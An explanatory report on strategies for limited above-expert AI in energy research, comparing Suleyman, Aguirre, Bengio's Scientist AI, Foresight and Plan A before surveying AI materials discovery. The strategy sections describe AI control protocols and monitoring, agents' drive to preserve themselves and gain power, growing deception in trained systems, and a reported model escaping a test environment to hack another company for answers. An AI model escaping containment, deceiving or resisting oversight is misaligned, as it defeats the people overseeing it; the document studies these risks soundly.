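# Limited above-expert AI for energy and resource technology: the strategy, its evidence and its risks

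## What is limited above-expert AI, and why aim it at energy?

Limited above-expert AI is artificial intelligence that does a stated set of tasks better than the best human specialists, and that its builders deliberately limit in other ways. An example is a system that designs battery materials better than any chemist. It proposes compounds, predicts how they will behave and ranks them for testing, but it cannot run a company or write its own successor. Some researchers and companies want to build such systems for energy, materials and natural resources, and to rely on them, either for now or permanently, instead of building a machine that outperforms people at everything. They hope to get much of the benefit that others expect from that machine, at far less risk.

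Computers already outperform experts at some tasks. They passed people at arithmetic long ago, and the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The standard scientific example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Google DeepMind's own *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classes AlphaFold as superhuman because it makes these predictions more accurately than the most capable scientists. The label covers only that task. AlphaFold does not plan drug trials or choose which disease to study. Calling a system "above-expert" therefore means little without naming the task and the specialists it is compared with.

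In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) thinks the list of such tasks could grow very long. Engineers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve a score. If they can write down a score for a discrete, well-defined task, he argues, they can probably train a narrow system that beats people at it. Predicting the voltage of a given battery compound is well-defined in this sense, but deciding which battery problem deserves ten years of a laboratory's time doesn't seem to be, and much research consists of decisions like that.

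Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is most usefully defined as AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, but the term is used in other ways too. Google DeepMind researchers observe in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that people often use it as shorthand for various highly capable systems. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of AGI and related terms, including one that requires a strong AI to be conscious. According to leaked documents that Aguirre mentions, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. Aguirre defines "full" AGI as AI that can do roughly all intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts, with no help or oversight. No single person meets that standard, and an AI that did could run a company.

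Superintelligence goes further still. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His definition covers wisdom and skill in dealing with people as well as creative scientific work. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do badly at much that a single person finds easy, such as holding a conversation. The battery designer doesn't qualify either, however good it is at designing batteries, because its ability is limited to one field. Company language can blur this distinction. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, writes about "medical superintelligence" and other domain-specific kinds, which would be only above-expert AI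 on Bostrom's definition.

These definitions help explain why the battery designer cannot run a company or write a successor. Running a company takes the breadth and independence of AGI. Writing a successor could lead to superintelligence. Aguirre expects that once AI does AI research as well as human researchers, its capability will probably grow far beyond theirs.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing its own actions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The loosest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, so even a thermostat would count. A 2023 definition requires actions that keep contributing to a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. The paper itself treats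 agency as a matter of degree, along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, the complexity of goals, and generality. An above-expert system can be hardly an agent at all, as AlphaFold is, and an agent can be nowhere near above-expert, such as an assistant that books the wrong flights.

### Four kinds of limit

Builders can restrict an AI's subject area, its autonomy, its capability, or its access to tools and the outside world. They can apply any one of these restrictions without the others.

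A driverless taxi is limited to a narrow subject area, roads, but has few other limits. It chooses every action itself, it controls a real car, and nobody caps how well it may drive. Google Maps also deals with roads but has less autonomy. It works out a better route than most people could and displays it, and the driver is free to ignore it.

A developer could limit only an AI's level of skill by training a general assistant to the competence of an ordinary professional and no further, while still letting it handle any subject, use the web and run errands unsupervised. Aguirre would impose such limits by capping training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer could instead limit only access, by keeping a system of unlimited range and skill on a sealed computer and letting people take nothing but blueprints from it.

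Restrictions on who may use an AI are a separate matter, but they also come up in energy research. In *Accelerating Materials Science with AI and Robotics*, a policy memo for the US Department of Energy, Ball (2024) suggests that if the department trains a model on sensitive data, it might have to give only selected users access and monitor how they use it.

Researchers who grade AI systems also rate some of these properties separately. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) has one scale for performance, whose highest level is systems that outperform every human, and another for breadth. An earlier scheme from Google DeepMind had only two levels of breadth, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected and proposed five. Their objection matters here because an AI that designs batteries well would need chemistry, physics and some knowledge of manufacturing, which makes it far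 broader than a chess program but far narrower than AGI.

Aguirre argues that limits make an AI safer by making it more predictable. A chess program may play moves that nobody foresaw, but it will go on playing chess. General-purpose models can do kinds of things their makers didn't expect. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text accurately, and it gained many abilities they had neither predicted nor intended. Aguirre considers AI most dangerous when it combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. What he calls tool AI can be extremely capable, as long as it doesn't combine high levels of all three and its makers' control keeps pace with its power.

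An AI limited to one subject area can still know about others. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Drexler (2019) gives the example of a translation system, which might work better for knowing psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, though its job is still to turn one text into another. An AI that designs batteries might likewise do better for having absorbed all of chemistry. The limit would then apply to what the system does, while its knowledge could support many other uses, so the limit would be a weaker guarantee than the chess program offers.

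### Why energy and resources

Suleyman's economic argument is that "energy drives the cost of everything." Smelting metal, making fertiliser, pumping water and running data centres all take energy, so cheaper energy lowers costs well beyond the energy industry. He cites an estimate that electricity consumption will rise 34% through 2050, and he predicts cheap and abundant renewable generation and storage before 2040, with AI playing a big part. He leads a business that develops AI and gives no calculation for the 2040 date, but the reason for choosing energy holds without that date.

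Progress in energy also tends to depend on new materials, and Ball points to the better batteries needed for clean energy and the exotic magnets needed for fusion. Yet researchers look for new materials much as they did half a century ago, with graduate students mixing, making and measuring candidates by hand. There are more ways to arrange matter than there are atoms in the universe, so searching by hand covers almost none of them. AI can help by predicting how a given material will behave (property prediction) or by proposing materials that might behave in a desired way (inverse design). Ball estimates that a programme of datasets, models and one or two pilot robotic laboratories would cost $130 million to $240 million, and that even moderate improvements to battery materials could be worth tens or hundreds of billions. That value depends on finding the improvements, and he does not estimate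 how likely that is.

The third attraction is that people can check the results. A chemist who distrusts an AI's recipe can make the compound and measure it without following the AI's reasoning. Few subjects are so easy to check; an AI's advice on economic policy might take a decade to judge, and economists would still disagree about the result. In materials research, machines can also do part of the checking. A self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, suits routine work that varies one thing at a time, such as the ratio of two elements or the temperature of a furnace. Ball lists thin films, solar-cell materials, polymers and battery materials as good candidates, but concedes that some other classes are unsuitable. He also rates the safety risk as low compared with that of automated biology laboratories, where a customer might order the genetic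 sequence of a pathogen, though he notes that many new materials are dual use, meaning they have both harmful and peaceful uses.

Physical testing has its own limits. An afternoon of measurements cannot show whether a battery will last fifteen years, and a compound that passes every laboratory test has completed only the first of four stages on the way to use. In discovery, researchers find something that works, perhaps a few grams of it. In scale-up, engineers learn to make it by the tonne, at steady quality and an affordable cost. In demonstration, the technology is built at full size and run in real conditions for long enough to convince lenders and regulators. In deployment, manufacturers build factories and customers buy in quantity. The order is not strict, since researchers may have to return to discovery if a compound proves too expensive to make. Ball cites a literature review that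 found it takes roughly 20 years for basic research to lead to economic growth. The battery designer works mainly on discovery, so it directly affects only part of that time.

### Where the idea came from

The modern argument began in 2012 with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in which Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend an institute devoted to preventing an AI catastrophe. One of his objections was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent, when it could instead be a tool. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and the runners-up, and a person decides. His example of a tool was Google Maps. He argued that programmers can leave out the execution, even in an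 AGI, as long as calculating and executing are separate steps in the code. His tool was therefore limited only in its autonomy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he recast the proposal as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". He had already explained his doubts about machines that only answer questions, in a passage that Katja Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 15*, part of her 2014 reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He wrote that to answer a hard question, a system has to decide what to find out, how to interpret it and which of countless possible answers to give. He argued that these decisions require goals, so a system would need goals even if it took no action beyond answering.

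Bostrom's book, also from 2014, sorted possible AI systems into four types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own towards long-range aims. A tool is a system that its makers did not design to pursue goals. Pocket calculators already count as superintelligent oracles within a very narrow field. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom held that each type could more or less imitate the others, so they differ in how people try to control them but hardly at all in what they could ultimately do. This is a problem for anyone who relies only on limiting autonomy, because an oracle is in effect a slow genie if people carry out every blueprint it gives them.

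Grace's next instalment, *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, partly answers the worry about deception. Suppose the tool searches for a plan that people could carry out, and scores each plan by what would happen if they did. An excellent plan that sounds terrible would then score higher than a mediocre one that sounds persuasive. If the tool instead searched for the words most likely to bring about the result, it would favour persuasive ones. People could still miss a perverse side effect of the plan, but the search would not have favoured plans that hide one.

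Drexler analyzed AI as a growing set of services rather than as a machine. Each service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in a bounded time, and agents are one optional product among many. Engineering design was among his main examples. He argued that it breaks down into separate tasks, none of which needs an agent, and that human guidance adds value to the work instead of slowing it. The battery designer comes fairly directly from this idea. But Drexler's services were meant to be comprehensive when taken together and included developing new AI, so the whole set had no bounds. This differs greatly from Aguirre's proposal, in which the whole stops short of AGI.

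Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality quite well, even though language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. Language models are broad from the start, and Google DeepMind's safety report describes a clear trend towards general-purpose systems. Limiting an AI's subject area may now mean restraining a general system, rather than building a small one as people could imagine when Drexler and others made their proposals.

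### The alternatives

The limited-AI strategy has two alternatives, and it must be judged differently against each. One is to build superintelligence soon and let it solve energy along with everything else. Its supporters, as Aguirre reports them, say it could cure all diseases, reverse ageing and achieve breakthroughs in energy. If they are right, and if people could control the result, limited AI would be slower, and people would go without those benefits in the meantime. Suleyman doubts that such control is possible. He writes that nobody he has met can give a reassuring answer to how people would contain and align a system designed to keep getting smarter, which every laboratory and government would have to do indefinitely. Aguirre adds that solving this technical problem would still leave the dangers of concentrated power and of war between states racing for the technology.

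The other alternative is to use no above-expert AI and leave energy research to human scientists with conventional software and weaker AI. That avoids any new dangers from machines that outperform the people supervising them, but it leaves researchers with the slow search by hand that Ball describes. Advocates of the limited strategy have to show that it would bring useful technology forward by enough to justify the added risk. Abstaining would also mean giving up some existing systems, including AlphaFold.

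## What versions of the strategy have been proposed?

Five versions of the limited-AI strategy appeared in 2025 and 2026. They came from Suleyman at Microsoft, the physicist Aguirre, a group of machine-learning researchers led by Yoshua Bengio, the nonprofit Foresight Institute, and the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. Their proponents all want much of what people hope to get from superintelligence without building it yet, but they disagree about which limit makes an AI safe enough to rely on, and some would ban systems that others depend on. None of the five is mainly a plan for energy. Suleyman's comes closest, because clean energy is one of its three leading uses. The other proponents argue from the benefits to science or to the economy as a whole.

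### Keeping each system to one field

Suleyman published his version, "humanist superintelligence", in November 2025, when he announced a new Microsoft team to build it. Each system would be designed around a particular problem, stay mostly within one field and have restricted autonomy. It could outperform every specialist in its field, and he sets no ceiling on its skill. He argues that a series of focused systems is easier to contain and align than a single self-improving machine that can do everything. He claims only that the difficulties are less severe, so some could remain.

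His evidence comes from medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of notoriously hard published cases, while doctors solved about 20% at best. This result supports the claim that an AI built for one job can beat the specialists. It is weaker evidence that such an AI is easy to contain, because MAI-DxO does its narrow job by coordinating general-purpose language models.

Some of the uses Suleyman lists are also hard to reconcile with limiting each system to one field. Besides medicine and energy, he wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, get things done and cope with daily life, which would need to be about as broad as a general assistant. He promises "real restrictions on autonomy" but doesn't list them. In energy, he expects AI to help carry out carbon removal as well as suggest methods for it, so at least some of his systems would do more than propose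 plans.

### Keeping autonomy, generality and capability apart

Aguirre would restrict AI systems according to how they combine autonomy, generality and capability. "Engineering the future", the ninth chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, sets out the test. The least troublesome systems have only one of the three properties. A bot that bids in auctions acts on its own but is neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak and passive, while AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, is extremely capable at one thing. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and he says they will take major efforts to manage. He would prohibit any system that has all three to a high degree. He doesn't claim that all other systems are safe, but compares them to a chainsaw, which can maim its owner but, unlike a pet tiger,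 has no plans.

The battery designer from the previous section shows how a system could drift towards the prohibited combination. If it only answers chemists' questions, it is very capable and moderately broad, but hardly autonomous. Its owners might then let it order chemicals, run a robotic laboratory for months and decide which projects to drop. Each step would save time, and none would obviously make the system more than a tool. Developers can use the test to see which direction is dangerous, but not to determine how much autonomy is too much. Aguirre's caps on computing power are easier to measure, but they restrict only capability.

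Aguirre also wants developers to build composite systems, in which several AI components and some ordinary software work together in ways that people can follow. Some components might be opaque, but none would be close to AGI. The whole system could still be highly general and capable, much like Drexler's collection of services. Control would keep it a tool, and Aguirre defines control more exactly than most. He says people must make the important decisions, and where the system acts alone, its makers must guarantee how far its actions can go. The guarantee must include a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already publish such figures.

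He hopes that mathematical proof can push the number close to zero. A programmer would write a program to have some property, such as always letting a person switch it off, and then prove that it does. When he wrote, programmers could do this for short programs and simple properties. He expected AI to help extend the method to much longer programs, and perhaps to AI systems themselves, but he called the plan very ambitious.

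Aguirre thinks people can probably manage Tool AI as long as it stays about as powerful as the most advanced systems of early 2025. Developers have gone well past that level. By July 2026, one of OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into a different company to look for the answers. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discusses the incident in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Aguirre's assurance therefore doesn't automatically extend to tools built from today's best models. Someone would have to argue separately that those tools are manageable, or build the tools from weaker models.

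The Foresight Institute turned much the same idea into a scenario, the Tool AI Pathway. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts, wrote the scenario and revised it in response to the experts' comments. In the scenario, which runs to 2035, developers focus on powerful AI with limited agency that assists people instead of acting autonomously, and society gets many of the benefits that others expect only from AGI. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents the scenario as a starting point for criticism, not as a prediction.

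Aguirre was one of the people they consulted, so the scenario develops his proposal more than it independently supports it. The others included the economist Anton Korinek and Bradley Love of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Foresight also worked with Metaculus, a forecasting website, to publish questions about the scenario's main milestones, and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. Critics can therefore challenge the scenario with specific forecasts, which Suleyman's description of his systems is not definite enough to allow.

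### Removing the goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) see agency itself as the main danger. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep itself running and gain power, because both would help it reach that goal. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. In their analysis, agency depends on intelligence, on how strongly a system pursues goals, and on its affordances, meaning the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be extremely intelligent but has no affordances. The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals of its own and only answer questions.

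The Scientist AI proposed by Bengio and colleagues would have a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability of each possible answer to a question. Both parts would track their uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues argue that these probabilities are enough to design good experiments, so nobody would have to train an AI to pursue discoveries.

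For example, suppose a battery loses capacity after a few hundred charges. One theory is that particles in an electrode crack, and the other is that the electrode reacts with the liquid around it. The system gives the first theory a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. It also predicts that an X-ray scan would show cracks with probability 0.9 if the first theory is right, and 0.1 if the second is.

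If the scan shows cracks, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first theory to (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 0.93. If it shows none, the probability falls to about 0.14. Either way the chemists learn a lot. They would learn nothing from a test whose outcome was equally likely under both theories. The system can rank the possible experiments by how much each is likely to change these probabilities, and the chemists can choose one and run it.

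An AI's answers can also influence the world. A published election forecast might change how people vote, and an AI that had learned to forecast accurately might favour self-fulfilling forecasts. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues would keep the training objective independent of what happens in the real world. They would also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence.

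The researchers who proposed Scientist AI set no ceiling on its capability. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computing power brings the system closer to it. They therefore expect a Scientist AI to become safer as it grows. They expect agents to become less safe, and cite experiments in which AI systems became more prone to deception as their developers trained them with more computing power. The evidence about agents is partly experimental, while the case for the Scientist AI is mathematical, and its firm guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite computing power. Any real system would fall short of that limit, so its safety would depend on how good its approximation was.

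A user could also undo the main restriction fairly easily. He could ask the AI what to do next to achieve some goal, do it, report what happened and ask again. The AI and the user would then together act as an agent, with the AI planning and the user carrying out the plans, much like Bostrom's oracle that works as a slow genie. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and rely on security, law and technical safeguards to prevent it.

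Their paper lays out a research plan, with quicker and less ambitious versions to fall back on if AGI arrives early. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to pursue it. Besides helping scientists, a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for other AIs. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the system would block the action if the risk exceeded a limit people had set. The proposal therefore allows for agents, such as one that runs a chemistry laboratory under this check.

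### Stopping at the level of the best people

The newest and most permissive proposal is "Plan A", a long scenario announced in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation, unlike the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which was a forecast and ended badly. Six people wrote Plan A, including Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

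Under Plan A, the United States and China agree on a capability ceiling and raise it together. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the arrangement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Companies keep training general-purpose models, but only up to the ceiling. The governments stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the top human expert in basically every profession. Companies can still make more copies of the models after that. Alexander writes of millions to billions of copies, and Kokotajlo imagines them thinking a hundred times faster than people.

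These systems would be AGI. Each would roughly match the best specialist, and would surpass experts mainly by being faster, cheaper and more numerous. Kokotajlo compares them to a new population of workers that doubles once or twice a year and does only desk work at first, then physical work too once robots are available. Bostrom did not count the scientific community as a superintelligence, and a billion expert AIs would be something like a second scientific community. That helps explain how the plan's supporters can call this level a pause.

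They chose this level because they think people can still control AI at it, even if the AI's goals are somewhat wrong. The AIs stay in secured data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything each AI does and report anything suspicious to human monitors, while separate teams keep trying to defeat the monitoring. Kokotajlo argues that this can work for tasks at human level because a human expert can still judge the result. Alexander says none of these measures would contain a superintelligence.

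Governments also restrict what the AIs can do to the physical economy. AI-run industry must stay inside special economic zones, and production of robots and computing power can grow no more than fourfold a year. A review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes its figures for 2032, when the United States is allowed 80 million robots and a permit for one costs about $200,000. The reviewer largely endorses the plan but calls this cap the hardest part to negotiate, because any formula for dividing the robots would favour one country over the other.

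Plan A also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, in which governments allow existing AIs to keep running but ban the creation of new ones. Kokotajlo guesses that even if AI had stopped improving in July 2026, the next twenty years would bring changes comparable to those the internet brought, because people have barely explored what current models can do. Under Plan S, energy research would rely on today's models and whatever laboratories, software and data people can build around them.

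### Where the proposals conflict

| Proposal | Subject area | Autonomy | Capability | Access to tools and the outside world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanist superintelligence | Mostly one field per system | Restricted, without details | May exceed every expert in its field | Not specified |
| Aguirre's Tool AI | Any, unless the system is also highly autonomous and capable | People make the key decisions | Below AGI, with caps on computing power | Guaranteed limits on what the system can do alone |
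| Foresight's Tool AI Pathway | No single field | Assists people, with limited agency | Powerful, but short of AGI | Works mainly through its users |
| Scientist AI | Any | No goals of its own | No ceiling | Answers questions |
| Plan A | Any | Agents under constant monitoring | Rising ceiling, then a pause at top-expert level | Secured data centres and special economic zones |

Suleyman would mainly limit the range of tasks an AI can do, while Plan A would mainly limit how good it can be at them. Suleyman would let an AI battery designer become far better than any chemist, provided that it stuck to batteries. Under Plan A, a general model in 2036 would be only about as good as the best battery chemist, but it could also plan the pilot plant, draft the permit application and negotiate with suppliers. Suleyman rejects that kind of breadth. A company could also run a million copies of the Plan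 A model, and most of the promised progress comes from having so many expert-level AIs. Plan A's ceiling is meant for general models, so specialised programs like AlphaFold could presumably continue.

Their reasons for expecting safety also differ. Kokotajlo relies on human experts checking the AI's work by reading it, which they can do if the AI is no better than the best of them. A system that is far better than every chemist may produce work that no chemist can judge by reading. Its owners would have to rely on laboratory measurements, and on the hope that an AI that knows only its own field can do little damage outside it. Laboratory measurements work well for batteries, but it is doubtful that the AI would know only its own field if companies build their specialists out of general models.

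Aguirre would prohibit Plan A's systems because they are general, highly capable and autonomous enough to take most jobs, and he wants to prevent that combination. Constant monitoring might answer part of his objection, since he allows autonomy within guaranteed limits, but he wants a failure probability that people have good reason to believe. Red-teaming, in which people or other AIs try to defeat the safeguards, can give some evidence about failures that somebody has thought to look for. Kokotajlo himself says that the AIs of the mid-2030s would be aligned, but not robustly. They would seem honest and work hard, but nobody could prove that they would behave the same way in untested situations.

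Aguirre would cap computing power because more of it brings AI closer to AGI, whereas Bengio and colleagues think more of it makes the right kind of AI more trustworthy. Both could be right about the systems they have in mind. But a rule that limited only the number of operations would treat both kinds of system alike, so a regulator would also have to know which kind a company was training.

Because of these disagreements, a success for one version may be weak evidence for another. AlphaFold is good evidence that a narrow program can beat specialists, which supports Suleyman's and Aguirre's proposals, but it doesn't show that governments could safely run a billion general agents. An accident with a general agent would count against Plan A much more than against a program that only predicts the properties of materials.

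### What they promise for energy

Suleyman gives the only detailed list. He expects AI to help produce lighter, much cheaper batteries, as well as carbon-negative materials, which take up more carbon than their production releases. He also expects it to get more out of existing power grids, water systems, factories and supply chains, find ways to remove carbon dioxide at a useful scale, and help make fusion power work. Some of these advances, such as better batteries, begin with a discovery, whereas a grid operator could use better software on equipment already in place.

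He gives no costs or intermediate targets for any of them. His only date is 2040, for cheap renewable power and storage. Cheap power by then would not by itself show that AI had made much difference, because solar panels and batteries were getting cheaper long before anyone could use modern AI to design them.

Aguirre uses energy as one example of his general claim that Tool AI can provide almost everything people want from AGI. He says human physicists with better tools can do the nuclear physics. He also suggests a national programme of AI for science, which the US Department of Energy would run with the government's main funders of general science and medical research. Such a programme could plausibly host work on batteries and fusion, but he doesn't estimate what it would achieve. He concedes that some benefits would come later without AGI, though his example is curing disease.

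Bengio and colleagues single out healthcare as an area that would benefit from faster science. Their method should apply at least as well to energy materials, where chemists can often test a prediction within days and feed the result back. The design of a Scientist AI therefore suggests it would be useful for energy, but Bengio and colleagues don't work through an energy problem. In its announcements, Foresight promises major benefits in general terms and leaves the specific technologies to be described in the scenario.

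Alexander expects Plan A's AIs to solve approximately all of humanity's problems along with AI alignment, and his favourite example is a cure for cancer by 2035. Energy also matters to the plan because its scenario has American output growing by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. Seven years of 80% growth would make the economy about 61 times as large. Even if each dollar of output needed only a tenth as much energy as before, the country would need about six times as much energy in total.

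Output in dollars is a poor guide to physical needs, and the reviewer of *Plan A by AI 2040* thinks growth of 30% to 60% a year is more likely. Even that would make the economy about 6 to 27 times as large in seven years. The plan therefore needs large amounts of cheap energy early for its growth forecasts to come true. Anyone who cites Plan A as a route to abundant energy is assuming that the AIs and robots can build power plants about as fast as they build everything else.

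### How long the limits would last

Suleyman wants people to stay in charge permanently, whatever progress researchers make on alignment. He is less definite about the specific limits. He writes that until someone knows how to contain a superintelligence, people need to understand the routes towards it as well as those away from it. He gives no date or condition for relaxing the restrictions. Aguirre would keep AGI and superintelligence closed off "at least for a while". He argues that people could still have the benefits later, once someone can guarantee that these systems are safe.

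Bengio and colleagues think a limited system could be a step toward superintelligence. One of their three main uses for a Scientist AI is to help researchers build smarter AIs more safely, a job they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. Someone who supports the Scientist AI because it has no goals might not support this eventual use.

Plan A has the clearest schedule. Governments would hold AI at expert level from the mid-2030s while the AIs work on alignment. Around 2040, if people are very sure of the result, they would give the AIs final control over a few critical things, such as whether anyone can launch nuclear weapons, and superintelligence would follow. If alignment remains unsolved, governments can extend the pause indefinitely. Alexander says people should wait until 2100 if the AIs ask for that long.

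He still concludes that the delay before that handover should last decades at most. The agreement might collapse, as arms-control treaties have. A country might have hidden a small share of its chips, which he estimates at about 1.5%, and could use them to build something dangerous after a decade or more. Chips and training methods also improve every year, so eventually a university's computers might be enough. The risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics also continue during the delay.

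Plan A's authors put the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even then there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

The length of the pause matters a great deal for energy, because Ball's figure of roughly 20 years from basic research to economic growth is longer than the time left until 2040. If that pace held, a battery material that a limited AI discovered in 2030 would reach wide use around 2050, ten years after superintelligence was due under Plan A. A temporary version of the strategy can deliver much new energy technology of its own only if it also shortens scale-up, demonstration and deployment, or if the pause lasts much longer than planned.

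## How does AI search for new materials, and what has it found?

An AI search for a better battery material starts with millions of crystal structures that exist only as computer files and, if all goes well, ends with a few grams of powder. People call almost any stage of this process a "discovery", so this section distinguishes four kinds of material. A predicted material is one that should be stable according to a calculation. A made material exists in a laboratory, and someone has confirmed what it is. A useful material does some job well enough to compete with existing materials, and a manufactured material comes out of a factory at a price customers will pay.

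*From prediction to realization*, a review of AI for inorganic materials, reports that AI had identified millions of stable structures by the time of its publication, but chemists had made only several hundred of them.

### From a list of elements to a sample

Proposing structures is the easy part of the search. A computer can go through a database of known crystals and swap one element for a similar one, such as sodium for lithium. A generative model instead learns patterns from hundreds of thousands of known crystals and produces new arrangements of atoms. Microsoft's MatterGen is a diffusion model, a type of generative model that engineers train by scrambling known crystals and having the model undo the scrambling. The trained model can then start from random atoms and arrange them into a plausible crystal.

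Newer generative methods don't always outperform older ones. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* compared four generative techniques with simpler ones. Swapping ions in known compounds was better at producing new, stable materials, though many closely resembled the originals. The generative models were better at finding new structural frameworks and, given enough training data, at targeting a chosen property.

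Most possible arrangements of atoms would turn into something else, so researchers compare each candidate's energy with that of the other materials its atoms could form. Suppose that elements A and B form one known compound, AB, whose energy is 0.40 electronvolts per atom lower than that of the separate elements. The atoms in a proposed compound, A₃B, could instead form a mixture of AB and leftover A. Half of the atoms would be in AB, so the mixture's energy would be 0.20 electronvolts per atom lower than that of the elements. A₃B would be more stable than the mixture if its energy were 0.25 lower, but if it were only 0.17 lower, A₃B would be less stable by 0.03 electronvolts, or 30 millielectronvolts, per atom.

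The convex hull is a boundary marking the lowest energy that any combination of known substances can reach at each composition. A candidate's energy above the hull is the energy per atom that it would release by separating into the lowest-energy combination. In the example, the higher-energy version of A₃B is 30 millielectronvolts above the hull. The lower-energy version becomes part of the hull, with a value of zero, and counts as stable. Researchers often keep candidates slightly above zero too, because calculations have errors and some unstable materials last anyway. Diamond, for example, lasts even though it would release energy by turning into graphite.

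An unstable candidate looks stable in this comparison if nobody has calculated the energy of the more stable compound that its atoms could form instead. The calculation also usually describes matter at absolute zero, while chemists make these materials in furnaces.

The energies come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation of how electrons arrange themselves around atoms. DFT takes too long to run on every proposed material, so researchers train a surrogate model on past DFT results. The surrogate estimates the energy in a fraction of a second, and researchers then recheck only the promising materials with DFT. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) tested surrogates as filters of this kind in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*.

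An earlier version of that work, *Matbench Discovery*, found that stable crystals were up to five times as common among the best surrogates' 10,000 most stable predictions as in the test set overall. It also found that a surrogate can be accurate on average and still classify many unstable materials as stable, because most candidates lie close to the hull. An error of 30 millielectronvolts hardly matters for a compound 300 above the hull, but it determines whether the A₃B in the example is classified as stable.

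Once the list is short enough to test, researchers have to decide what to try first. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI would favour experiments that best separate rival theories. A materials researcher often just wants a better material, and a common rule for that is expected improvement. For each possible experiment, the computer takes the amount by which the result might beat the best one so far, counts zero if it would not, and averages over the possible results:

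expected improvement = average of max(result − best so far, 0)

Suppose the best battery electrolyte so far has a conductivity of 10 units. One new recipe is equally likely to give 10 or 11, so its expected improvement is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Another has a 20% chance of giving 16 and an 80% chance of giving 5. Its average result is only 7.2, but its expected improvement is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so researchers following the rule test it first. A bad result wastes only one experiment, because they can keep using the old recipe. The computer updates its predictions after each result and applies the rule again.

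Language models can also choose which materials to simulate. Roy, Devanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alloy Composition Optimization Using Molecular Dynamics*, let one pick the next alloy of iron, chromium and manganese to simulate, for 50 rounds per case. By changing a few per cent of the atoms, it found an alloy with a simulated strength of 18.7 gigapascals, several times that of the best commercial steels. However, the simulation covered only a small block of atoms, and real metal is full of defects that weaken it.

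Knowing a compound's crystal structure doesn't tell a chemist how to make it. The chemist has to choose starting powders, temperatures and times, and the first attempt often fails. *Autonomous decision making for solid-state synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) introduced an algorithm, ARROWS³, that chooses the powders and learns from failed attempts. If the powders first react to form a very stable by-product, too little energy may be left to form the target compound. The algorithm then selects powders expected to avoid that by-product. Earlier methods gave chemists a fixed ranking of recipes, which didn't help if the top few failed.

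In a self-driving laboratory, robots then mix the powders, heat them and measure the product, usually by powder X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so the pattern of peaks helps identify the material. In Rietveld refinement, software adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. This step is hard to automate. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) explains that the standard score for the match can make a wrong model look good or a right one look bad, so experts insist on looking at the plotted pattern before they accept a result. Software such as *Dara* (2025) now compares several possible explanations of a pattern instead of settling on one.

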